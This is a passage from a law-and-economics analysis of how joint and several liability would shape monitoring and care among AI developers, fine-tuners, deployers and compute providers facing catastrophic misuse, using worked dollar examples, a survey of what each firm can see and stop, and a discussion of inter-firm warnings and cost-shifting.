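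Joint liability can still raise what firms expect to pay, even when they can all pay in full, if a victim might win against one and lose to another. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, describe a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants, where the victim has an independent 50 percent chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the victim expects to recover $50. Under joint and several liability, a win against either defendant recovers the full $100, and the chance of at least one win is 75 percent, so the victim expects $75. Each defendant's expected payment rises from $25 to $37.50. AI cases could easily produce such split outcomes, since a compute provider has defences that a developer lacks. But the total paid never exceeds the loss, so Holmstrom's result still applies.

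People who dislike risk are a partial exception. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that a rule punishing every member but one after a bad result can sometimes produce ideal effort even though the payments balance. A court seems unlikely to adopt such a rule, because it would have to explain why it had exempted one of the firms.

### Charging each firm for the harm it adds

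The more practical remedy is to stop requiring the payments to add up to the loss. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed this for farm runoff, where an authority can measure the pollution in a stream but can't trace it to particular farms. Every suspected polluter would pay according to the total pollution in the stream. The payment could be a tax that rises as pollution exceeds a target (with a subsidy when it falls below), a fixed penalty for missing the target, or both. A farm that pollutes a little more would then bear the full cost of doing so.

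The equivalent for AI would be to charge each of the four firms the full $60 billion after a catastrophe. Together they would owe $240 billion, four times the loss, and the state would presumably keep whatever it collected beyond the victims' $60 billion. This looks a lot like a collective sanction, although every firm did contribute to the catastrophe. It also wouldn't solve the problem of firms that can't pay, since the fine-tuner would still lose only its $50 million and the deployer only its $1 billion.

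Cooter and Porat would soften the charge by making each polluter pay only for the group's excess over the ideal amount of harm. If everyone responds as intended, there is no excess and nobody pays. This is appealing for pollution that a regulator can measure week by week. But a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and in the example above even ideal care leaves a 0.33 percent chance of one each year, so a group of firms that had all taken ideal care could still face the full bill.

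A more restrained approach, from Miceli and Segerson (1991), in *Joint liability in torts*, is to charge each party for the harm that its own conduct added. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, work out the charges for two firms, *a* and *b*. Let *Hₐ* be the expected harm if only *a* is careless, *H_b* the harm if only *b* is, and *Hₐb* the harm if both are. Assume there is no harm if both are careful. A firm that is careless on its own pays for all of the harm. If both are careless, *a* pays *Hₐb* − *H_b* and *b* pays *Hₐb* − *Hₐ*. Together they pay

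*Hₐb* + (*Hₐb* − *Hₐ* − *H_b*)

which equals the actual harm only if the part in brackets is zero. When it is positive, the firms pay more than the victims lost, and when it is negative, they pay less and the victims go short.

Feess and Hege (2001), in *Safety Regulation and Monitor Liability*, object that payments exceeding the harm would discourage firms from useful activities. The rule is also hard for a court to apply. A judge can estimate the harm an attack caused, but the charges depend on how much harm it would have caused if one of the firms had behaved differently.

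### Whether one firm's precaution replaces another's

The part in brackets also determines how one firm's care affects the value of another's. Carvell and colleagues use it to sort accidents into three types.

Two precautions are substitutes if either one alone would prevent most of the harm. An attacker who asks a deployer's chatbot for help with a pathogen has to get past both the developer's refusal training and the deployer's filter. If the filter is excellent, the refusal training matters less, and each firm is tempted to rely on the other.

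Two precautions are **complements** if one firm's carelessness is enough to cause most of the harm. Suppose the developer and the compute provider each store a copy of the model's weights. A thief needs only one copy, so the developer gains little by guarding its copy if the provider leaves the other exposed.

Two firms' precautions are **independent** when each firm's failure causes its own damage. An attacker might use the deployer's chatbot to plan to poison a city's water, and separately rent chips from the compute provider to run hacking agents against a port. Better user screening by the deployer would stop the poisoning, and better customer checks by the compute provider would stop the hacking. A court might well treat these as two injuries. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, describes a similar case in which one hunter carelessly shoots a man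 in the arm and another shoots him in the leg. Each hunter can pay for the wound he caused, so joint liability isn't needed.

The table shows two equally responsible firms whose combined carelessness causes $60 billion of harm.

| Amounts in $ billion | Harm if only one firm is careless | Charge to each for the harm it added, if both are | Total charged | Effect of splitting the $60 billion equally |
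|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 10 | 50 | 100 | Too little care |
| Independent | 30 | 30 | 60 | The right amount |
| Complements | 50 | 10 | 20 | Too much care |

Joint and several liability does worse than an equal split in the last two rows if the victims collect everything from the richer firm and that firm can't recover any of it from the other. Carvell and colleagues find that the richer firm then takes too much care and the other too little, whatever the type of precaution. They conclude that theory alone can't predict whether limiting joint liability will increase care overall, so they turned to data on accidental deaths.

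Excessive care is a concern even when mass casualties are at stake, because it can mean spending heavily on a precaution that isn't worth its cost. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, describes two factories beside a lake. A filter costs each factory 6, and contamination would cause 10 in harm. If one filter is enough to protect the lake, one factory should buy it, but each expects to pay only 5 for the contamination, so neither does. If the lake needs both filters, the pair costs 12 and isn't worth buying. But once one factory has installed a filter, the other would be the sole cause of any contamination and would owe the whole 10, so it buys a filter too. Changing the shares can't prevent this, because a factory with a working filter isn't liable for any share.

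Complements cause a different problem for the rule that charges each firm for the harm it added. Suppose that the theft of either copy of the weights would lead to the full $60 billion loss, and that both firms are careless. If the developer had been careful, the thief would have stolen the provider's copy, so the developer added no harm. The same is true of the provider. Neither owes anything, and neither has a reason to improve while the other stays careless. Courts face a similar problem when they ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* describes a solution suggested by the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third)*. A party counts as a cause if it belongs to a group whose careless acts were together enough to cause the injury, and those acts would not have been enough without its own.

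Economic models of the AI supply chain tend to treat one firm's safety work as a substitute for another's. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), for instance, safety training by the model's provider and by downstream firms adds together, and the provider may invest too little. This analysis concerns everyday errors rather than catastrophes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak safety rules for downstream specialists alone can make the final product less safe, while suitable rules for both the specialist and the original developer can make it safer.

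*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* concludes from the economics of accidents that when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages it to invest too little in prevention. The ARCH Act's exemptions for deployers and most compute providers have this weakness. The problem is small if the developer can take the same precautions more cheaply. It is much larger when the precautions are complements, as with the two copies of the weights, because a developer can't make up for a break-in at someone else's data centre.

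### When the court can see who was careless

The argument so far assumes that a firm pays after a catastrophe whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing. Landes and Posner showed that joint and several liability can then give every firm the right incentive, even though the payments add up to no more than the loss. This result requires that the court can observe each firm's care and compare it with the right standard.

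Suppose the standard requires a firm to spend $219 million a year on care, and all the other firms meet their own standards. Complying is the firm's cheapest option, because it spends $219 million and owes nothing. If it spends nothing, it is the only careless firm and expects to pay 1 percent of $60 billion, or $600 million a year. If it spends $100 million, it still has an expected liability of $360 million, for a total of $460 million.

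Kornhauser and Revesz also show that the firms won't all settle into carelessness. If they were all careless, they would together pay for the whole loss, which would be more than the combined cost of complying. At least one firm would therefore be paying more than its own compliance would cost, and would do better to comply.

Several liability can weaken a firm's incentive to take care. Kornhauser and Revesz imagine two firms dumping waste at the same landfill, where one keeps to the legal limit and the other exceeds it. If the court charges the careless firm only in proportion to its waste, the victim bears the rest of the loss, and exceeding the limit may be profitable. In an AI misuse case, the attacker could take the place of the careful firm. If the court assigned half the liability to a terrorist with no money, a developer whose carelessness made the attack possible would owe only the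 other half.

The assumption about what courts can observe is strong. Carvell and colleagues point out that if the standard were clear and correct, firms would comply and cases with several careless defendants would be rare, but they are common.

A bad standard of care also leads to the wrong precautions. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* (Korsten, Franchini and Van Coile, 2026) models courts that treat compliance with a fixed building code as reasonable care. In that model, builders follow the code even where it demands too much or too little for a particular building. AI safety standards would be at least as vulnerable to this problem, because the right precautions can change with each new AI model.

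Liability also deters a firm less when it can't pay the full damages. The deployer in the $60 billion case can lose at most $1 billion, so a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year gives it an expected loss of $10 million. It would rather accept that risk than spend $219 million on care, however clearly the court explains the standard.

If a court can measure how careful each firm was, it has another option that doesn't depend on a single standard. Feess and Hege designed a rule for several safety checks that all have to fail before harm occurs. With two firms, each starts with half the loss and then pays more if it was less careful than expected, with the other firm paying correspondingly less. Firm *i*'s payment is

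(*L*/2) × (1 + *rⱼ* − *rᵢ*)

where *r* is the failure rate the court would have expected from a firm's safety check, divided by its actual failure rate.

Suppose that the developer's filter should miss 10 percent of dangerous requests but misses 20 percent, so its *r* is 0.5. The deployer's filter performs as expected, so its *r* is 1. After a $60 billion loss, the developer pays $45 billion and the deployer pays $15 billion. If both filters had performed as expected, each company would have paid $30 billion. For an attack that has already got past the deployer, the worse filter raises the developer's expected payment from $3 billion (10 percent of $30 billion) to $9 billion (20 percent of $45 billion). The $6 billion increase equals the expected loss added by the worse filter, which is 10 percent of $60 billion. The developer therefore bears the full cost of its carelessness, and the two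 payments still add up to the loss.

This doesn't contradict Holmstrom, because the payments depend on each firm's care as well as on the size of the loss. The simple formula applies only when the checks fail independently. A jailbreak that gets past the developer's filter may well get past a deployer's filter built on the same model, which complicates the calculation.

Under a negligence rule, a firm that expects the others to meet the standard, and owes nothing as long as it does so itself, has no financial reason to check on them. The exception is when reasonable care includes supervising someone else, as it might for a building contractor whose subcontractor lays a bad foundation. The Adams estate's claim against Microsoft depends on a similar idea. Joint liability is more likely to encourage monitoring when a firm could have to pay even if it took reasonable care, because the standard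 is unclear or liability is strict.

### Strict liability and firms that can't pay

Kornhauser and Revesz found that under strict liability, firms take too little care whether or not their liability is joint. Their landfill example shows why this happens when damage grows faster than the amount of waste. Suppose the damage equals the square of the total waste. Two firms that dump 10 units each cause damage of 400 and pay 200 each. If one firm dumps 11 units instead, the damage rises by 41, to 441, but that firm's proportional share rises by only 31, to 231. The other firm has to pay the remaining 10 of the increase, although it dumped no more than before. Joint liability makes no difference here, because both firms can pay and the victim recovers everything either way.

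The choice between joint and several liability and several liability matters when one firm is insolvent. The insolvent firm ignores the damage under either rule. The solvent firm must pay for all the damage under joint and several liability, so it cuts its own dumping to the best level in the circumstances. It dumps more under several liability because it pays only its own share.

But the extra burden can push the second firm into insolvency, and then it too stops caring about further damage. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. For firms with a moderate amount of money, several liability leads to less dumping because it leaves them with a bill they can still pay, so neither rule is better in every case.

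The developer in the $60 billion case is in something like this position. Under several liability it owes $24 billion and can pay. Under joint and several liability with reallocation, it owes $47.16 billion but has only $40 billion, so any loss above about $51 billion would cost it the same $40 billion. Joint liability therefore gives the developer more reason to prevent a catastrophe but less reason to contain one. If a faster shutdown would reduce the loss from $60 billion to $55 billion, the developer would save $2 billion under several liability and nothing under joint liability, where the compute provider would receive nearly the whole benefit.

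### When a firm pays for someone else's care

A firm deciding whether to monitor another compares the cost with the fall in its own expected loss. Let *Bᵢ* be the amount that firm *i* would have to bear after a catastrophe, *p₀* the chance of catastrophe without monitoring, *p₁* the chance if the monitoring works, and *c* the cost. Let *q* be the probability that the firm can both detect a failing and get it corrected. The firm will monitor if

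*q* × (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *Bᵢ* > *c*

If *q* is zero, the firm won't monitor however much it stands to lose.

Suppose the deployer could screen its users properly for $100 million a year, and this would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1.0 to 0.6 percent. The expected loss would fall by 0.4 percent of $60 billion, or $240 million, so the screening is well worth its cost. Assume for now that *q* is 1, so anyone who pays for the screening is sure to get it. The table shows how much the screening would save each party.

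| Savings in $ million a year | Several liability | Joint and several, victims collect from compute provider | Joint and several, with reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 96 | 96 | 160 |
| Fine-tuner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Deployer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compute provider | 24 | 139.8 | 75.8 |
| Victims | 115.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 240 | 240 |

Under several liability, no firm would pay for the screening on its own, although the developer's benefit falls only $4 million short of the cost. Almost half the benefit goes to the potential victims, who can't pay because they don't yet know who they are. The deployer, which would do the screening, saves only $4 million a year under any of the three rules because it can never lose more than $1 billion.

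Under joint and several liability with reallocation, the developer saves $160 million by paying $100 million, so it would pay the deployer to screen or require screening as a condition of access. If the victims collected from the compute provider instead, the provider, rather than the developer, would have enough at stake to do so. The rules on contribution and reallocation therefore affect which firm monitors, as well as who pays after a catastrophe.

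The two large firms would still try to leave the cost to each other. With reallocation, the developer is $60 million better off if it pays for everything, and the compute provider gains $75.8 million without paying. The developer might ask the provider to pay half, which would still leave the provider $25.8 million better off. But the provider can refuse, knowing that the developer has good reason to pay the full cost anyway.

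At other prices, free-riding could prevent the screening. If the screening cost $60 million, each of the two firms would be willing to pay for it alone, so each might wait for the other to pay. If it cost $200 million, neither would pay alone. Sharing the cost would leave them about $36 million better off in total, but they would have to agree on how to divide it.

An agreement could also work without joint liability. Under several liability, the $100 million screening saves the developer and the compute provider a combined $120 million, so the provider would need to contribute only a little over $4 million to make it worthwhile for the developer. Joint liability helps here by making the agreement unnecessary. It matters more for screening that costs between about $124 million and $240 million, which the four firms wouldn't buy under several liability even if they pooled their money.

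The shortfall also appears when the deployer can vary the amount of screening. If every $100 million spent on screening cuts the chance of catastrophe by two-fifths, as in the first example, the best amount to spend is $219 million a year. The developer would pay for about $40 million under several liability and about $140 million under joint liability with reallocation. The compute provider wouldn't add anything in either case, because even its first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

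A simpler law that made the developer alone liable for the whole loss, as the ARCH Act would in this case, could give it the same incentive to screen. The developer would still lose its entire $40 billion, screening would still save it $160 million a year, and it would have no other liable firm to wait for. Adding the compute provider gets the victims the other $20 billion and gives a second firm a reason to monitor, but it doesn't increase the developer's own incentive.

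These stakes depend on percentages of responsibility that a jury would usually decide and that firms can only guess in advance. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintentional harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. About 36 percent put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the blame again. In 27 to 73 percent of those cases, depending on how the researchers counted, some of the AI system's share moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

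A jury in a case of catastrophic misuse would probably blame the user far more, since the user would be a terrorist or another criminal. If the jury assigned the user half the responsibility, the developer's saving from screening under several liability would fall from $96 million to $48 million, and the compute provider's from $24 million to $12 million. Under joint and several liability with reallocation, the savings would stay the same as long as the solvent firms also had to cover the user's share.

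Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors who knew about joint liability would invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim could collect. They explained the liability rules to survey participants and showed them what the percentages of fault they assigned would mean in dollars. Explaining joint and several liability raised the proportion of findings that put at least 1 percent of the fault on the deployer by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Jurors in a real trial with thousands of victims might feel more pressure than participants in a survey about a leaked manuscript.

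Monitoring can also replace some of the care it is supposed to encourage. Carvell and colleagues note that a subcontractor may be less careful when the contractor supervises closely. The deployer in this example has little care to cut back, because it had only $4 million a year at stake. But a larger deployer might well leave the filtering to a developer it knows is watching.

The calculations so far assume that money spent on monitoring always produces working screening. If the developer has to commit the $100 million in advance, its $160 million stake justifies the expense only if the screening has more than a 62.5 percent chance of working. At 50 percent, the developer would expect to save only $80 million, so it wouldn't spend the money. The compute provider wouldn't pay $100 million even if the screening were certain to work.

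## What each firm in the chain can see and stop

A firm gains from monitoring a partner only if it can notice a failing and get it corrected. Its chance of doing both, *q* in the condition for monitoring, varies widely along the AI supply chain. A developer may be able to read an attacker's messages and close the account within minutes, while the company renting out the chips sees little more than its customer's name and bill.

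### A developer that keeps its weights

Every request to a closed model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can usually see the customer's account, payment method and request, as well as the model's answer. Its filters can block answers, and its staff can review flagged conversations and limit or close accounts.

Developers do close accounts used for hacking. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut out five hacking groups with ties to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing it, closing accounts and warning the targets, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

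Closing an account works fairly well against a hacking campaign, which may last for weeks and need the model throughout. It does much less against someone who needed a single answer and already has it. A ban may also fail to keep the person out. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account the year before the attack, and found a second account only after the attack.

A developer also can't tell who is dangerous just by being able to read everything. Suppose 100 of its 100 million users are planning an attack, and its filter flags 95 percent of them but only 0.1 percent of everyone else. The filter will flag 95 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, many of them probably biology students, security researchers and novelists. Only about one flagged user in 1,050 is dangerous. If someone who knew these customers could clear 99 percent of the innocent ones and none of the attackers,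 about one in twelve of the remaining users would be dangerous, and staff could realistically investigate them all.

The developer often doesn't know who a user is because it sees only the deployer's business account, which may have thousands of people behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic let deployers attach an anonymous code to each user's requests. The code lets the developer tell users apart, but it still needs the deployer's help to identify them.

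The developer has considerable power over the deployer. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that a large provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may have built its whole product on the provider's service. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that moving to another model can be expensive because an application often relies on one model's quirks. A threat to cut off access is therefore serious, but it is also crude, since a developer that cuts off a medical app to stop one user also cuts off the clinics that use it.

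### A developer that has released its weights

Most of these powers end when the developer posts the weights online. A downloaded copy runs on someone else's computers and need not send anything back to the developer. The developer may know how many people have downloaded the files from its official page, but it can't see what they ask the model, and it has no user accounts to close. It could sue a user for breaking the licence if it learned of the breach and could identify the user, but a lawsuit would be little help after a catastrophe.

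The developer's best chance to prevent misuse therefore comes before release, when it can still test the model and decide to keep it closed. Joint liability could well change that decision, but it can't enable the developer to monitor how the model is used after release, however much the developer stands to lose.

Firms can sometimes see how people use open-weight models. Many people use these models through companies that host them, and a host can see accounts and requests much as the developer of a closed model can. If someone rents chips and installs the model privately, firms can see only that they rent chips. No firm in the chain can see someone who runs the model on their own hardware.

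### The fine-tuner

A fine-tuner knows what data it added and can test how the model's behaviour changed. It can refuse to train on suspicious material or to sell the result to a suspicious buyer. But Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues class fine-tuning firms among the intermediaries that typically don't deal with end users, so a fine-tuner may hear about misuse only if the deployer reports it. A fine-tuner that hands over the altered weights loses control of them, as the original developer would.

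A fine-tuner that works through the developer's interface is probably the easiest partner in the chain to supervise, because the developer can inspect the training data and test the altered model before anyone uses it. If the fine-tuner starts from downloaded weights, the developer may never learn that the new model exists.

### The deployer

The deployer is closest to the user. A bank that gives its staff an AI assistant knows their names and jobs, and can tell that a question about money laundering came from the compliance department. A company that runs a free chat app may know only a user's email address. Either deployer can close a user's account, restrict what the product does, or add its own filter.

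Deployers know much less about what is upstream. A developer, a cloud platform and a deployer can each add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation sees only the instructions it added, although any of these instructions can significantly change the model's behaviour. A deployer that notices a dangerous answer may not be able to tell whether the model, another firm's instructions or its own instructions caused it. It can report the problem or change supplier, but it can't retrain a closed model.

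Reed and colleagues point out that a risk may arise only when several firms' technologies are combined, and appear only once someone is using the finished system. A developer and a deployer could each test their own part thoroughly and still miss the risk.

The deployer is an attractive monitor because it is close to the user, but in the $60 billion example it had too little at stake to pay for screening on its own.

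### The compute provider

A compute provider has to know how much its customers use in order to charge them. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, list operations, chip hours and energy among the things cloud firms already measure precisely. They compare a cloud firm's ability to cut off a customer immediately with a bank's ability to freeze an account.

These measurements make a large training run much easier to detect than misuse. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the ARCH Act's threshold, would take about 69 million chip hours, or 20,000 chips running for nearly five months, which no cloud firm would overlook. The fine-tuning job described earlier, at 6 × 10²² operations, would take about 42,000 chip hours, or 100 chips running for two and a half weeks. A job of that size could be almost any company's project. Running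 an existing model to plan an attack might take only a few chips.

A cloud provider usually can't tell from the bill what a customer is doing, and has often promised not to look. Some cloud firms also sell "confidential computing", which encrypts customers' data even while the chips are processing it. A cloud firm that serves models through its own interface may see more, but it is then acting partly as a deployer.

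A compute provider can't see the content, so it relies on knowing who the customer is. American efforts to require such checks date to an executive order President Trump signed in January 2021. Three years later, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud firms verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist malicious hacking. In March 2026, Curl and Rozenshtein still described the status of customer-check requirements as "in flux".

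A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. They include companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export limits.

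Data-centre operators now have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers. But the rule targets companies from particular countries, so an American planning an attack from a rented server in Ohio would pass the ownership test.

### How far along the chain a firm can see

Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a firm can see in its supply chain its "accountability horizon". A firm knows the companies it contracts with, but it may understand little about companies even one or two steps further away, and may not know that they exist.

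Part of the reason is commercial. Reed and colleagues think firms probably keep their knowledge of risks to themselves to protect confidential information. The other reason is that the chain keeps changing. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a video system that detects a face and then sends the image to a separate recognition service, which has suppliers of its own. Which companies take part depends on what the camera records, so nobody can list them all in advance. They conclude that typically no one is in overall control.

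Cen and colleagues offer the best available picture of the parts of the supply chain that individual firms cannot see. They started with 36 developers and ran automated Google searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom from the resulting news articles, press releases and company blogs. Removing doubtful entries and organisations with fewer than three mentions left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. They checked 50 records by hand and confirmed 45. They could no longer check the sources for four of the others, and the fifth listed an established relationship as proposed.

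The industry was highly concentrated. The best-connected tenth of companies held 80 percent of the ties. Computing and hardware was the most concentrated area, where ties among 740 companies were about as concentrated as if 18 equally connected companies had held them all. The equivalent for models was about 28 out of 1,204. This is encouraging for getting firms to monitor one another, because a handful of large suppliers could set conditions for much of the industry.

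The same data also suggest that a supplier cannot directly see many of the organisations downstream of it. OpenAI had 311 supply ties with other organisations, but 852 organisations were two steps downstream of it. Together AI, which hosts models, had 78 ties and 877 organisations two steps downstream. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, appears in the data as a user of OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI has to rely partly on Microsoft, which knows this customer directly.

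These two-step figures overstate real dependence, since a company that buys from Microsoft may not use OpenAI's models. The map also counts ties without measuring how much money or computing power passes through them, and it leaves out private deals. More importantly for misuse, its searches started from large developers and its filter removed the most obscure organisations, so it would miss participants such as anonymous fine-tuners and small resellers.

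A firm can still influence companies beyond its horizon by requiring each partner to supervise the next, but the arrangement can fail at any link. If each partner has an 80 percent chance of passing a requirement on and enforcing it, the requirement works 80 percent of the time across one link, 64 percent across two and 51 percent across three. In the earlier example, a developer with $160 million at stake would spend $100 million on screening only if the screening had more than a 62.5 percent chance of working, so it would pay for screening two links away but not three.

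The table ranks the main relationships, with 1 for the best visibility or the greatest power to act. The rankings are rough judgements and would change with the contract.

| Who watches whom | What the watcher can see | Rank by visibility | What the watcher can do | Rank by power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer watches a fine-tuner using its interface | Training data, the altered model and its use | 1 | Refuse the job or switch the model off | 1 |
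| Developer watches a deployer using its interface | Requests and answers, but seldom who the users are | 2 | Block requests or cut off the deployer | 2 |
| Fine-tuner watches a deployer it has sold a model to | What the deployer reports | 4 | Enforce the contract, or withdraw the model if it hosts it | 4 |
| Deployer watches its developer | Answers and published test results | 3 | Complain or change supplier | 5 |
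| Compute provider watches a firm renting chips | Identity, payments and amount of use | 5 | Cut off the chips | 3 |
| Developer watches a rival developer | What the rival publishes or chooses to share | 6 | Warn it | 6 |
| Developer watches a fine-tuner using downloaded weights | Almost nothing, unless the result is public | 7 | Sue over the licence | 7 |

The compute provider is the only firm in the table that ranks higher on its power to stop misuse than on its ability to see it. It can cut a customer off completely, but it often has no good way to tell which customer to cut off. Joint liability might therefore lead compute providers to check more identities and refuse more unfamiliar customers without detecting misuse much better. They would do better if developers or the police told them whom to investigate. The ARCH Act mostly exempts compute providers from joint liability.

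### Warnings between firms

By sharing information, firms can learn what others have seen without having access to each other's systems. A developer that bans a dangerous user may be the only company that knows about the danger. Unless it tells someone, the user can go to a competitor.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement is voluntary, and most fine-tuners and deployers don't belong to the forum. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the members tell one another.

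The law requires firms to report some incidents to governments, but not to other firms. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a deployer using the same model might not hear about them. A misuse attempt that the developer blocked would not normally count as an incident, although it might be the most useful thing to tell a competitor.

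Joint liability gives firms a reason to warn their partners, since each could have to pay for the other's failure. But it also gives them a reason to avoid putting warnings in writing. A written warning proves that the sender knew about the danger, and a victim's lawyer will ask why the sender didn't do more. The recipient, once warned, can no longer claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. A legislature could reduce this problem by preventing plaintiffs from using a warning sent promptly as evidence of carelessness.

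### Users whom nobody in the chain supervises

Some attackers have no relationship with any firm that could monitor them. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning about hacking by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. The agency attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to the wide availability of hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." (An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model.) Developers originally built the frameworks for security testing.

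The developer of a closed model still monitors it when an illegal reseller sells access, whereas nobody may be monitoring an open model on private hardware. The developer sees every request from the reseller's accounts, but mistakes the many unknown people behind them for a few paying customers. It may notice that the pattern of use looks wrong, and it can then close the accounts. Liability could plausibly make developers look harder for resellers, but it has no comparable effect on open models already in circulation.

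The NCSC's account also shows that the targets of an attack may see it better than anyone in the supply chain. According to Martin, the agency found the current tools noisy and easy to detect, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agency therefore addresses its advice in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* to the organisations under attack. This is reassuring about ordinary hacking, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. The reassurance doesn't extend to a biological attack, which may have no visible target until people fall ill.

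### What closer monitoring would cost

Most of the people a developer monitors are not planning any misuse. In the example of 100 million users, an investigator who read every flagged conversation would read those of about 100,000 innocent people. Some would have discussed an illness, a legal case or an unpublished invention. People who expect a stranger to read their messages may not ask for help they need.

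Passing conversations between firms also adds risk, because each copy can be stolen or misused. American law generally restricts when companies that carry or store people's communications can disclose the contents, with an exception for telling the government about an emergency that threatens life. How far this law applies to chatbots is unsettled. A firm could avoid much of the problem by sharing only an account's identifying details and the type of threat, but the recipient would then find it harder to spot a mistaken accusation.

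Monitoring also exposes business secrets. Curl and Rozenshtein note that tracking activity on a cloud firm's servers in detail could reveal how its customers train their models. Many customers would be revealing this to a competitor, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon both rent out computing power and build AI products. Cobbe and colleagues found that AI providers could use customers' data and applications to improve their own services. A start-up might reasonably suspect that a supplier asking for its usage records wanted to copy its product. An independent auditor could inspect the records without handing them to the supplier, at some extra cost.

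Curl and Rozenshtein separately worry that government officials with broad authority to make cloud firms cut off customers could use it against companies that the governing party dislikes. Customers might also move to providers in countries with weaker rules, where nobody would check them.

Competition law matters most when the firms sharing information are rivals. Developers that exchange details of an attack are fairly safe from antitrust liability, at least in the United States. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and very different from information about prices. A 2015 statute exempted such sharing from antitrust law, although Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Neither the 2014 statement nor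 the statute was written with biological threats in mind.

Agreeing to act on the information is riskier than exchanging it. If developers kept a common blacklist and all refused to serve anyone on it, a company on the list could accuse them of an illegal boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The guild argued that it was protecting its members from wrongful copying, but the court held that this didn't justify the boycott. Developers would have a much better reason for refusing to serve a suspected terrorist. They would be safer still if each made its own decision after receiving a warning, and if the customer could appeal.

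## How firms pass liability on

A developer that stands to lose $40 billion in a catastrophe can raise its prices, make its customers promise to cover its losses, buy insurance, leave the riskiest work to a company with little money, or turn customers away, all without monitoring anyone. A deployer can switch to a supplier that the courts can't reach. Some of these responses pass on only the cost of the liability, while others also pass on the reason to be careful. A developer that charges more to cover expected claims still gains by preventing an attack, but it gains nothing if a rich customer has promised to reimburse every claim.

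### Raising the price

Tsoy works out how an AI provider and its business customers would share the cost of accidents. One provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its access fee, chooses how much safety training to add for its own product, and finally decides how much to sell.

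Each firm and the provider take the other firms' deals as given and divide the gain from their own deal according to their bargaining power. If they don't agree, the firm operates without the model. In the basic version, only the customer firms pay for accidents, but the provider still has some reason to prevent them because customers will pay more for a safer model.

Suppose a model saves a deployer $100 million a year, running it costs the developer $20 million, and accidents cost the deployer $30 million. That leaves $50 million to divide. If the firms have equal bargaining power, the deployer pays the developer a fee of $45 million and each firm makes $25 million. A new law then moves a third of the accident costs, $10 million, to the developer. There is still $50 million to divide, so the fee rises to $55 million and each firm still makes $25 million.

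Safety spending is also the same under either law. If a measure by the deployer costs $5 million and prevents $6 million in accidents, the two firms are $1 million better off together, so they agree to it. But the developer pays for its safety training before the two firms bargain, and the deployer then captures half the benefit. If the developer spends $5 million on training that prevents $6 million in accidents, it gets only $3 million of the benefit and loses $2 million. With only one customer, it won't pay for the training, but it would with ten such customers because the same training would protect them all.

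Tsoy proves that when a regulator splits existing liability between the provider and its customers, fees go up while profits and safety spending stay the same. If this held for catastrophic misuse, it would hardly matter which firm in the supply chain the law made liable.

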